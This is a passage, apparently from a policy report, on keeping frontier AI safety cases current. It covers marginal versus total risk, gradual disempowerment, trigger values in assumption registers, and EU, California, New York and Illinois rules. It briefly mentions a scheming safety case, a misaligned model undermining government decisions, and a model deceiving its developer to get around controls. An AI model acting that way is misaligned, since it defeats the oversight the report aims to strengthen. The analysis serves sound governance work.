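The last row matters most in practice, because companies seldom know much about each other's safeguards. Without that knowledge, OpenAI must still meet its requirements, but Anthropic may no longer be bound by its promises.

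### Real added risk and a rising total

The argument for such rules is that they reflect what a developer can change. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, strict filters on one model mostly burden biologists and security researchers who have legitimate questions. Anthropic argues more broadly that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

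Another argument concerns honesty. In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out that the company could always revise its policy and had said it might do so if others did not adopt similar commitments. Readers had easily got the impression that the policy was more binding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company will not keep. The paper also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

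thezvi doubts that any developer treats its thresholds literally, and expects a company to change or sidestep one if crossing it seems harmless. If that is right, a published exception with conditions is better than an unwritten one.

The objection is that every developer can follow its rule correctly while the total risk rises. OpenAI's condition, for example, is that an adjustment must cause no *meaningful* increase in overall risk. Suppose several companies adopt this condition, treat any increase below 5% as not meaningful, and make adjustments that each raise the current total risk by 4%. Ten adjustments across the companies would raise the total by 48% (1.04^10 ≈ 1.48), even though each one passed. If the companies measured the increase from a fixed date, only the first adjustment would pass, because the second would bring the increase to about 8%.

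A rule that lets developers match their weakest rival, or stay slightly above it, spreads that rival's safety standard to other developers. A careless company with 2% of the users could determine the standard for the other 98%. This adds little risk if attackers would have switched to the careless company anyway. It adds a lot if the careless company's model is slightly worse, if attackers do not know that its safeguards are weak, or if attackers can do more with two models together than with either alone, as in the experiments by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt.

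Whether the rival's behaviour is fixed matters even more. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the "risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". "Unavoidably" is accurate for an open model that people have already downloaded, but much less so for a competitor that is still deciding what safeguards to build, because that competitor is watching what Anthropic and OpenAI do. If each company treats the others' behaviour as fixed, together they can produce a level of risk that none would have chosen. OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead of the rival slows this process but does not stop it, since a rival with weaker safeguards can weaken them further.

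### Reporting absolute and marginal risk together

Anthropic addresses part of this problem by reporting both the absolute risk and the risk its models add. Its risk reports must assess, for each threat, the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It has also promised to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its models add little to what others already pose. According to thezvi, who welcomes the practice, the August report covers both kinds of risk.

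If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and partly relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The Trust can also request an outside review of any risk report, but had not done so for the August report.

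This practice makes it harder for a developer to excuse a dangerous product by pointing to its rivals, but it leaves nobody responsible for the total risk. If "low" meant a chance of catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 per year, and five developers each truthfully reported a low absolute risk, their combined risk could be almost 1 in 200 per year. Nobody can calculate this without a published number for "low".

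The developers largely concede the point. Google writes that its safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. A regulator with all the reports could add up the risks, but a developer acting alone can show only that its own contribution is small. A set of passing safety cases is therefore not evidence that the whole industry is safe.

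### The gradual disempowerment argument

The rules above assume that there will be capable institutions to do the adding up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken those institutions without any attack, accident or plot. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people control them on purpose, through votes, laws and what they buy.
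2. They also serve human interests because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make and pass on its ideas.
3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles. Competition pushes organisations to use it, because those that hold back fall behind.
4. As organisations need people less, they have less reason to serve them. A government that lives mainly on taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens' cooperation.
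5. Deliberate control weakens as well. Voters and officials rely on AI to tell them what is happening and what their options are, and people with less income have less influence as customers.
6. Losses in one area speed up losses in the others, since economic power shapes politics and culture, and both shape economic rules.
7. People may end up unable to reverse the process, although no AI system ever set out to take power.

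Dependence on an AI system can weaken an institution. Suppose a benefits office with 100 caseworkers introduces an AI system that decides claims well, and keeps ten people to check it. Five years later, none of the ten has decided a difficult claim from scratch. If the system then begins to reject one type of claimant unfairly, the staff may not notice, and if they do, they cannot run the office without it. Every step was sensible, and the service may have been better during those five years than before.

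The fourth step is the weakest. Many societies look after children and pensioners who do no paid work, because laws and customs require it and voters support it. People could keep such laws in force while machines did most of the work. But laws need someone able to enforce them, and the example of the benefits office suggests that this ability can fade while the law stays the same. The third step also holds only if AI replaces people almost completely. If people remain essential for even a few tasks, those tasks may become more valuable and give the people who do them considerable bargaining power. The argument establishes that the danger is plausible, but not when it would arise or how likely it is.

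### Which safety cases would register it

Hardly any of the cases and frameworks examined so far would count gradual disempowerment as a harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but a slow loss of competence across thousands of offices is not a single incident. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, disempowerment might count as irremediable, but it might not meet the criterion that testers can measure the capability behind the harm, because the harm comes from how many organisations depend on AI, which no test of a model measures.

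Anthropic comes closer to addressing the risk that institutions weaken as they come to depend on AI. One of the eight pathways in its August report is a model undermining decisions in major governments. But that pathway requires a misaligned model, and officials could also lose their skills while using a well-behaved one. Google comes closest, because it tracks AI research capabilities that might "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks" and mentions structural risks alongside misuse and misalignment. Its thresholds concern what a model can do, however, so they would not detect a society that had become dependent on a less capable model.

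The effects would change an input to several of the safety cases. In AISI's safeguards example, if emergency services weakened and experts re-estimated D, the damage per successful attack, their estimate would rise. In the cyber template, infrastructure would no longer be "hardened" once its owners stopped updating its defences. In Google DeepMind's scheming case, the premise about ordinary oversight would become even harder to defend. Someone writing a safety case can therefore look for these effects without deciding whether Kulveit and colleagues are right about the end point.

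Rules based on marginal risk almost entirely miss the problem. If the benefits office had not bought one company's model, it would have bought another's, so withdrawing any one product would not have kept the caseworkers in their jobs. Each developer's marginal contribution to the office's dependence on AI is therefore about zero, even though the developers created that dependence together.

A safety case that relies on an institution could instead include evidence that the institution can still do the job. The benefits office could have staff decide a random sample of claims each month without seeing the AI's answer, and run for one day a year with the system off. A hospital or a regulator could run similar tests. If the staff fail these tests, the developer's case should no longer count them as a safeguard.

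### How fast organisations are changing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer an opposing view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that how quickly AI affects the world will depend more on people and organisations than on its capabilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, institutions have time to notice their growing dependence on AI and respond, and the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

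Current figures mostly support the view that AI adoption is gradual, and they suggest that society has not yet reorganised itself around AI. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and its use at work is rising gradually. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

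However, averages can hide the organisations that matter to a safety case. More than 60% of US computing and publishing firms use AI, and Anthropic's own models write a large majority of the code it merges. The organisations that develop and secure AI are probably becoming dependent on it well before the average restaurant does. The surveys also don't measure whether users could manage without AI. An office that uses it daily to check spelling would recover from an outage in minutes, but one that uses it monthly to decide which factories to inspect might take longer.

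Slow organisational change can also hold back defenders more than attackers. A hospital that wants automated cyber-defence needs a budget, a contract, trained staff and time to connect the new tool to old equipment, while a criminal with a downloaded hacking scaffold needs none of these. If organisational change slows defenders but not attackers, slow adoption makes gradual disempowerment less urgent but Google's reliance on social adaptation more doubtful. Kapoor and colleagues' two claims fit together, because slow institutions are a good reason to start on resilience early.

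### Defences that improve

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without weakening the capability or limiting its spread. They recommend it as a complement to limits on models, because such limits get harder to maintain as the number of developers grows and block good uses along with bad ones.

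Bernardi and colleagues say society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it so that it does not cause the initial harm, or remedy the harm afterwards. For a biological attack, a supplier might check who is ordering dangerous material, a building might filter its air, and a hospital might have vaccines and spare beds. In AISI's calculation, the supplier's checks would lower the number of attempts or their chance of success, the air filter would lower the chance of success, and the vaccines and beds would lower the damage. Bernardi and colleagues also apply this approach to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers, so it covers slow harms as well as attacks.

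Public defences have a large advantage over one company's safeguards because they work whichever model the attacker used. An air filter is as effective against someone who used an open model as against a customer of OpenAI. Public defences are therefore one of the few measures that reduce total risk, for which marginal-risk rules make nobody responsible. Safeguards give defenders time to build these defences. If open models catch up with the frontier in about a year, strict safeguards on a new model delay its misuse by about a year, and most of the benefit of that delay depends on what defenders do during it.

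Developers should still be careful about counting defences that other people pay for in their safety cases. Google weighs the cost of better security against society's ability to adapt, but if it settles for weaker security, it keeps the saving while hospitals, companies and taxpayers bear much of the cost. A developer that relies on a public defence ought to name who runs it, show that it works against the attack in question, and give the date by which it will be in place. A defence that somebody might build is no reason to lower security today, though it may be worth a research grant. A defence that runs on AI must also not share the model's faults.

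### The BIG argument

Two groups have tried to bring society into the assessment itself. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, extend the safety case outwards from the model. They belong to the same York group as Feakins and colleagues. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness, connects the social claims to the technical ones, and keeps to established methods such as starting from hazards. It has four parts:

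1. An ethics argument explains the trade-offs between safety and other values, and why the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, accept them.
2. A system safety argument covers the whole system in which the model works, including its hazards, its backups and the people who oversee it.
3. An argument about purpose-specific models covers AI trained for one job, such as recognising pedestrians, and justifies the training and test data.
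4. An argument about general-purpose models covers dangerous capabilities and guardrails, with evidence from evaluations, audits and red teams.

Most frontier safety cases consist of the fourth part alone. The other parts change what counts as a complete argument. Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical hazard is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Developers address this hazard by penalising such recommendations in training. Under BIG, the case has to connect the hazard to the penalty, so that a doctor who finds a new hazard can see which technical claim needs to change.

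The system argument can also cover the kind of weakness seen in the benefits office. Habli and colleagues note that human oversight can fail when staff do not feel safe disagreeing with the AI. A hospital could ask its staff whether they feel safe doing so, or count how often they overrule the system and turn out to be right.

A regulator could hold an organisation to a BIG argument where it already has the power to reject one, as it does with a hospital trust or a car maker. The organisation that deploys the AI would have to supply most of the argument, though, because it knows the patients or the roads. The developer of a general-purpose model could be held to the fourth part and to what it tells its customers. It would struggle with the ethics argument, because it has no obvious way to find out whether everyone affected by a chatbot accepts the trade-offs. Habli and colleagues also concede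 that industries have adopted safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work, and a broader case will be harder to test than a narrow one.

BIG would not address the combined risk from many deployments either. A thousand benefits offices could each have a sound argument for a system they all buy from the same supplier, but none of those arguments would show that the country could no longer pay benefits if that supplier failed.

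### Silicon Boundaries

Silicon Boundaries, a project at Oxford, starts from society's total use of AI. Ben Caldecott and Jakob Thomä define the boundaries as thresholds beyond which AI's contribution to instability in society outweighs its benefits. The first version has 45 boundaries in nine categories, which include political stability, economic participation, health, security, financial stability and the environment. The "safe operating space" is the range of AI use that society can absorb without crossing any boundary. An assessor then examines how a company affects the path of AI use and the size of that space.

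*What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) assesses Anthropic shortly before its shares went on sale. It finds that the company's business directly affects 20 of the 45 boundaries. The business may ease pressure on four of these and add pressure on eight, and the evidence is mixed for the other eight. Anthropic's refusal to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance may help keep AI use within the safe operating space. Its huge commitments to computing capacity may push use beyond that space, because they give the company an incentive to fill the capacity. Published incident accounts may enlarge the space by giving regulators evidence to act on, while the concentration of economic power in a few firms may shrink it.

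This covers much of what the frameworks leave out, including dependence on a few suppliers, which every marginal-risk calculation misses. However, the main result is a direction of pressure for each boundary, which does not show how close society is to crossing it. Caldecott labels the diagrams of the safe operating space as illustrative, not as estimates. A company that adds pressure on eight boundaries could be nearly harmless or very dangerous, depending on how close society is to those boundaries and how much pressure the company adds.

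No developer could be held to a societal boundary as it stands, because the boundary applies to society as a whole, which many companies affect at once. If trust in elections collapsed, each company could blame the others. Someone would have to divide the total permitted effect into a share for each company. This is possible for emissions because everyone measures them in tons, but there is no equivalent unit for political stability or a shared sense of reality.

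Investors could make more modest demands of a company, such as asking it to disclose its environmental impact. Caldecott and Thomä found no figures for Anthropic's energy use, emissions or water use in its publications or its filing, although a gas-engine campus reportedly being built for it has a proposed permit for about 11 million tons of CO2-equivalent a year. They want investors to press the company for these figures and for a plan to limit the impact. Anyone can see whether the company has met these demands.

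A developer could apply the same idea to dependence by publishing how many hospitals, utilities and government agencies use its models for essential work, and how many of those have shown in the past year that they can operate without the models. It could report these two numbers without accepting blame for the condition of society, and a regulator could add them up across companies.

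## Setting expiry conditions and keeping a case current

An expiry condition is an observable event or measured value at which the developer must revise or withdraw the safety case. Monitoring a background assumption is useful to the case only if somebody has set such a condition. For example, if the developer counts the hospitals that depend on a model, somebody must decide what number is too high and what to do when the count reaches it. Google DeepMind's scheming case had an end date four months ahead, but the outside reviewers found no condition that would end it sooner.

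To help staff act on assumptions, a developer can keep a register that lists each assumption, the person who monitors it, what that person measures, the trigger value, and what happens when the measurement reaches that value.

### Older methods for watching assumptions

In assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army, planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan. They then pick out those that the plan depends on heavily and that could fail within its lifetime. For each one they choose a signpost, which is an event that would show the assumption starting to fail. They also choose shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. As a shaping action, an AI developer might pay for better checks at suppliers of biological materials. As a hedging action, it might rehearse restricting access to its model.

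Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, applied this approach to accidents. She proposed deriving leading indicators, measurements that give early warning, from the assumptions behind a system's safety design. Companies often track general figures instead, such as minor injuries, which may reveal little about the next disaster. A system can become dangerous without any part breaking if people start to use it differently.

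In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) offer a form for recording each defeater, or reason to doubt a safety case. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for good records, such as noting when to re-examine a defeater. A card records what the doubt is, why it matters, who examined it, when and where it arises, and how engineers monitor or reduce it. It also has a version number and a status, so a later reader can see whether the doubt is still open.

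One of Gohar and colleagues' cards concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. The safety case claims the drone reliably detects nearby aircraft because it combines several sensors. The card points out that a badly calibrated sensor can make the combined reading worse, and that the argument assumes sensor noise is the same in every environment. The problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too near the sun, but some airframes cannot use it. This detail is much more useful than "unless the sensors fail". However, a register entry also needs a value at which the operator must stop flying and a named person to monitor the problem. The card gives neither, though it records the reviewers' expertise. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in two case studies and leave user studies for later.

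A dynamic safety case, which Carlan and colleagues proposed for frontier AI in 2024, connects parts of the argument to measurements that continue after release. Lee and colleagues build on this idea with three software tools. One would update the case after every round of testing, another would let a government body or accredited outsider check it, and the third would store approved versions so that overseers can compare them. Gohar and colleagues point out that continuous monitoring is limited because somebody has to specify the triggers beforehand. A live display of every *known* route to Anthropic's models would have shown working filters throughout the eleven months when the contractor platforms had none.

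### A trigger for the number of attempts

In the invented misuse example, the developer assumes 20 attempts a year, and the uplift reaches the limit at 50. A register entry for this assumption might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | People make about 20 attempts a year, and the case fails at 50 |
| Who watches | A named threat analyst and a named deputy, neither of whom answers for sales |
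| What they measure | The current rate of attempts, estimated every six months |
| Trigger value | 22 attempts a year |
| What happens | Within one month, the developer strengthens the safeguards enough to stay under the limit or restricts access |

The trigger is far below 50 because attempts can increase between reviews and while the developer is responding. Suppose that attempts double every six months and that one review finds a rate just under the trigger, T. By the next review the rate is almost 2T. The fix takes another month, during which the rate grows by a further 12%. The developer stays within the limit only if

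T × 2^((6 + 1)/6) ≤ 50, so T ≤ 22.3

The table gives the highest whole-number trigger for other review intervals and growth rates, with the fix still taking one month.

| Time between reviews | Attempts double every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 23 | 11 | 2 |
| 6 months | 33 | 22 | 9 |
| 3 months | 39 | 31 | 19 |
| 1 month | 44 | 39 | 31 |

If the trigger is below 20, the case would expire on the day of release. With attempts doubling every six months, a developer that reviews its case once a year therefore has no valid case to begin with. The doubling time is also an assumption and needs its own entry. For comparison, the public list of AI hacking incidents roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, equivalent to doubling every seven or eight months, although the list counts published reports of a different crime.

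A trigger of 22 attempts a year is only slightly above the assumed 20. If attempts occur at random and average 20 a year, chance alone will produce 22 or more in about 36% of years. A 12-month count also understates the current rate when attempts are increasing. If they double every six months, the count is only 54% of the current yearly rate, so the analyst would see 12 attempts when the rate had already reached 22.

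Two triggers work better than one. When the rate reaches 22, the developer switches from six-monthly to monthly reviews, which wastes little effort if the alarm is false. When it reaches 39, the developer starts the fix. If a six-monthly review finds the rate already above 39, the developer does so immediately, without first moving to monthly reviews.

A separate trigger for each assumption can miss a combined change. With 20 attempts a year, the example reaches its limit when the assistant adds 0.25 percentage points to the chance of success per attempt. If attempts rise to 35 and the added chance rises from 0.1 to 0.15 points, the uplift is 35 × 0.0015 × D = 0.0525D. This exceeds the limit of 0.05D, although neither change would do so alone. The register therefore also needs an entry for the total uplift, recalculated at each review with all the current values.

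### Counting attempts nobody sees

The analyst cannot count most attempts, because an attacker may split a project into harmless-looking requests, use another company's model or run an open one at home. If monitoring detects one attempt in ten, 20 attempts a year produce two detections on average. The trigger of 22 attempts corresponds to about 2.2 detections, so the alarm has to be set at three. If attempts stayed at 20 a year, the alarm would still sound in about a third of years. If they rose to 50, it would fail to sound in one year out of eight.

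The developer therefore needs indirect measures that tend to rise and fall with the number of attempts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, suggests sources of information including bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, breaches of a model's use restrictions, and patterns of use in public forums and known malware. Each measure can also change for reasons unrelated to the number of attempts.

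| Stand-in | What else can move it | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Better or worse detection | Plant test accounts and record the share caught |
| Reported jailbreaks | A larger reward for reporting them | Compare only periods with the same reward |
| Posts about misusing the model | Publicity, or a move to private channels | Compare with posts about other models |
| Suspicious orders that suppliers refuse | New screening rules | Ask suppliers to reapply the old rules to a sample |

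Ban counts are much more informative when testers also plant accounts that imitate attackers. Suppose bans for suspected attempts rise from four to eight a year. If the monitors caught 20% of the planted accounts before and catch 40% now, the estimate is 20 attempts in both years (4 ÷ 0.2 and 8 ÷ 0.4), and bans rose only because monitoring improved. If the monitors still catch 20%, attempts have probably doubled, though with such small numbers the rise could be chance. The correction works only to the extent that the planted accounts behave like real attackers, so it will miss methods the testers have not thought of.

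A fall in bans should also be a trigger, because attackers may have learned to avoid detection or moved to a rival's model. Jailbreak reports are most useful as a warning about a different assumption, how long it takes to get past the safeguards. One confirmed universal jailbreak should start the response whatever the yearly count, because it immediately invalidates the safeguards calculation.

Stand-in measures can give only a rough estimate of the number of attempts, and a developer shouldn't present it as precise. If the plausible range is 10 to 60, it already includes the number at which the safety case fails. The developer can either lower the uplift per attempt until 60 attempts would be tolerable or say openly that it is accepting a risk it can't measure.

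### What the rules require

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers that sign it to give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. The report must argue in detail that the model's risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. The Code does not require a measured value, a named person to monitor it, or a fixed response for each condition, so "attackers become much more capable" might be enough. Signing is optional, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

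OpenAI similarly commits in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to documenting the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold, drawing on advice from its Safety Advisory Group and outside experts.

The rules differ most in what requires a developer to review its safety case. A developer can fairly easily follow a rule to review the case when the model changes, because it made the change and knows the date, but a rule that applies when the world changes depends on somebody noticing the change.

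| | Change in the model | Change in the world | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | New assessment before a deliberate change reaches the market | Update if a listed condition occurs, a similar model has a serious incident or near miss, or outside developments undermine the tests | New report every six months for the most capable models, with exemptions |
| OpenAI's framework | Update if capabilities materially change | Update if new uses materially raise the risk or a serious incident occurs | Decision every six months on whether to update, with exemptions |
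| California's SB 53 | New report for a new or substantially modified model | Incident reports; the developer sets its own criteria for updating its framework | Yearly review of the framework |

The EU Code goes furthest in covering changes in the world. Its examples of reasons to update include better evaluation methods, which would apply when testers find that a larger computing budget reveals new abilities. But its exemptions from the six-monthly report weaken this coverage where outside changes are easiest to overlook. A developer can skip the report if the model's capabilities, inclinations and "affordances" (roughly, its tools and access) have not changed, even if the number of attackers has tripled. The developer must still update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think the argument has been materially undermined, but it has no fixed date by which it must look for such grounds.

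The six-monthly duty also covers only a developer's most capable models on the market. An older or cheaper model can lose coverage when the developer releases a stronger one, although many people may still use the older or cheaper model. Booz Allen's test showed that new tools can still make such a model much more capable.

OpenAI's version of the six-monthly duty is weaker than the Code's. The Code requires an updated report unless an exemption applies, while OpenAI promises only to *determine whether* to update. OpenAI also exempts a model whose capabilities have not *materially* changed, and its exemption does not mention inclinations or affordances. Under a literal reading, connecting an unchanged model to a laboratory's ordering system would end the Code's exemption but not OpenAI's. OpenAI might still update the report under its general duty, because it lists new uses that materially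 raise the risk as an example of when that duty applies.

One outside change reduces a developer's duties under the Code. A model becomes exempt from the security commitment once a more capable model has publicly downloadable weights. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead. But it means a rival's open release can reduce a company's obligations just as total risk rises.

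California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year and comply with it. They must describe any criteria that trigger an update, but they choose the criteria themselves. They must also send the state a summary of any risk assessment of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law does not require a developer to revise a model's published report when the model's users or attackers change.

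Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An intrusion that hurt nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage could count as such an incident only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Many events that should make a developer reconsider an assumption would not qualify.

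New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to review their frameworks yearly, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law dropped the outside audits in earlier drafts but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

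From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could therefore confirm that the yearly review took place without finding out whether attempts had reached 50.

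A developer can make the audit more useful by putting its register into its framework. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a draft that preceded the signed law, requires developers to comply with their own frameworks and auditors to describe any material deviation. A missed trigger would then be a finding in the audit report. But this also gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep precise triggers out of the framework.

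### Intervals and the speed of change

The laws give developers hours or days to report an incident, but otherwise call for reviews only every six or twelve months. Changes that cause no single incident are therefore not considered until the next review. Yet by AISI's February estimate, the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete grows about 2.4-fold in six months. At the average rate that Roodman and Bye measured, a fixed budget buys 3.6 times as much AI work after six months.

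A report is also out of date by the time it appears. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report a month after the end of the period it covers, and several of the incidents described earlier came to light in between. A month is quick for a document of that size, but in the misuse example it is enough to break the entry. If the count is a month old at each review, the trigger has to allow for eight months of growth instead of seven:

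T ≤ 50 ÷ 2^(8/6) = 19.8

This is below the 20 attempts that the developer assumes, so the case would expire on the day of release. Moving to quarterly reviews would raise the trigger to 28, even with the month's delay. Cutting a month from the delay between counting and deciding helps as much as cutting a month from the time between reviews. The analyst should therefore report immediately that the trigger has been reached and leave the explanation for the next full report.

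Faster reviews are not always better in policymaking, however. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes a dilemma for governments, which can entrench ineffective rules by acting too early but leave people exposed by waiting. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. A developer has less reason to wait than a legislature, because it can tighten a filter and loosen it a month later.

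### Cost, evidence and false alarms

Keeping a case current takes skilled people away from other work. The outside review of Google DeepMind's case took about four person-months, and repeating that every quarter would occupy more than one person full-time. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that thorough records take significant time, and suggest filling in routine fields automatically and documenting the critical information first. A developer could also restrict the register to assumptions whose failure would invalidate the case. Checking twenty entries for half a day each per quarter would take 40 working days a year, which is manageable for a company that trains frontier models. Smaller companies that build on those models may need their suppliers to monitor some of the assumptions.

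Evidence can also arrive faster than anyone can read it. Software can compare thousands of measurements with their triggers and report only those that reach them. But if software also updates the case after every test, the case may soon contain an argument that nobody has read. One safeguard is to let the software add evidence but require a person to approve every change to a claim, an assumption or a trigger.

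False alarms become more common as the register grows. If each of 20 independent entries has a 5% chance of a false alarm at a review, the chance of at least one is 64%. Staff who investigate a false alarm at most reviews will start to expect the next alarm to be false too. Two-stage triggers help because the first stage leads only to more frequent measurement. A developer can also require two unrelated stand-ins to rise before it restricts access, but this will delay its response to a real change. For assumptions that could fail suddenly and cause enormous harm, such as the isolation of a test environment, accepting false alarms is better than waiting for confirmation.

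### Pressure to move a trigger

A trigger is easiest to agree on before release, when reaching it seems unlikely. By the time the count reaches 39, customers depend on the assistant, a competitor may have released a similar one, and somebody will suggest that setting the trigger at 39 was too cautious. Gohar and colleagues warn of a related problem, "defeater hacking", in which people omit or misclassify doubts to make a safety case look stronger.

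A developer can be right to raise a trigger when it has new evidence about another value in the calculation. If better public defences halved the damage per success, the example would reach its limit at 100 attempts a year, and the first trigger could rise from 22 to 44. A developer that raises the trigger because it has decided to tolerate more risk is changing its limit, and should say so.

A developer can make the second kind of change harder to disguise by requiring anyone who proposes a higher trigger to name the value that has changed and show the new calculation. It can also make restriction the default, so access narrows after a month unless a senior officer signs a published reason for keeping it open. Under the EU Code, the person who supports and monitors risk management must not also be responsible for the business that creates the risk. Signatories also keep a log of how and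 why each report changed. In California, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A determined company can still move a trigger, but these measures leave a dated record of the old value, the new value and the person who approved the change, which an auditor or a court could use.

### Releases that cannot be recalled

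An expiry condition assumes that the developer can still act when the condition occurs. After publishing a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw the copies, repair their safeguards or fall back on banning accounts. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases among ten critical gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety.

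The developer of an open model therefore has to apply the expiry conditions in advance, to the whole period in which people might use the model. In the misuse example, attempts that double every six months rise from 20 to 50 a year in about eight months. After three years there would be 1,280 a year, and to stay within the limit the model could add only about 0.004 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success, one twenty-fifth of the original figure. Attempts are unlikely to keep doubling for that long, but even if they levelled off at 100 a year, the model could add only half the original figure.

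Some of that risk might arise anyway if similar open models are likely to appear soon, but every developer can make this marginal-risk argument about the others.

A more useful reply is to postpone the irreversible step. The EU Code gives the example of staged access, in which a developer first limits the model to vetted users, widens access as monitoring results come in, and does not initially publish the weights. During that time, the developer can retest the model with new tools and withdraw it if a trigger is reached, and outside testers have time to find abilities that the developer missed. A few months without incident do not show that the weights will be safe to publish, because people who download them can remove the safeguards that applied to the hosted model.

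Withdrawing a hosted model can also take longer than planned if customers depend on it. In the misuse example, if restricting the model safely took four months instead of one, a developer with six-monthly reviews would need a trigger of 15, which is below the number of attempts it already assumes. The developer would then have to review more often, strengthen the safeguards before release, or help its customers prepare to work without the model.
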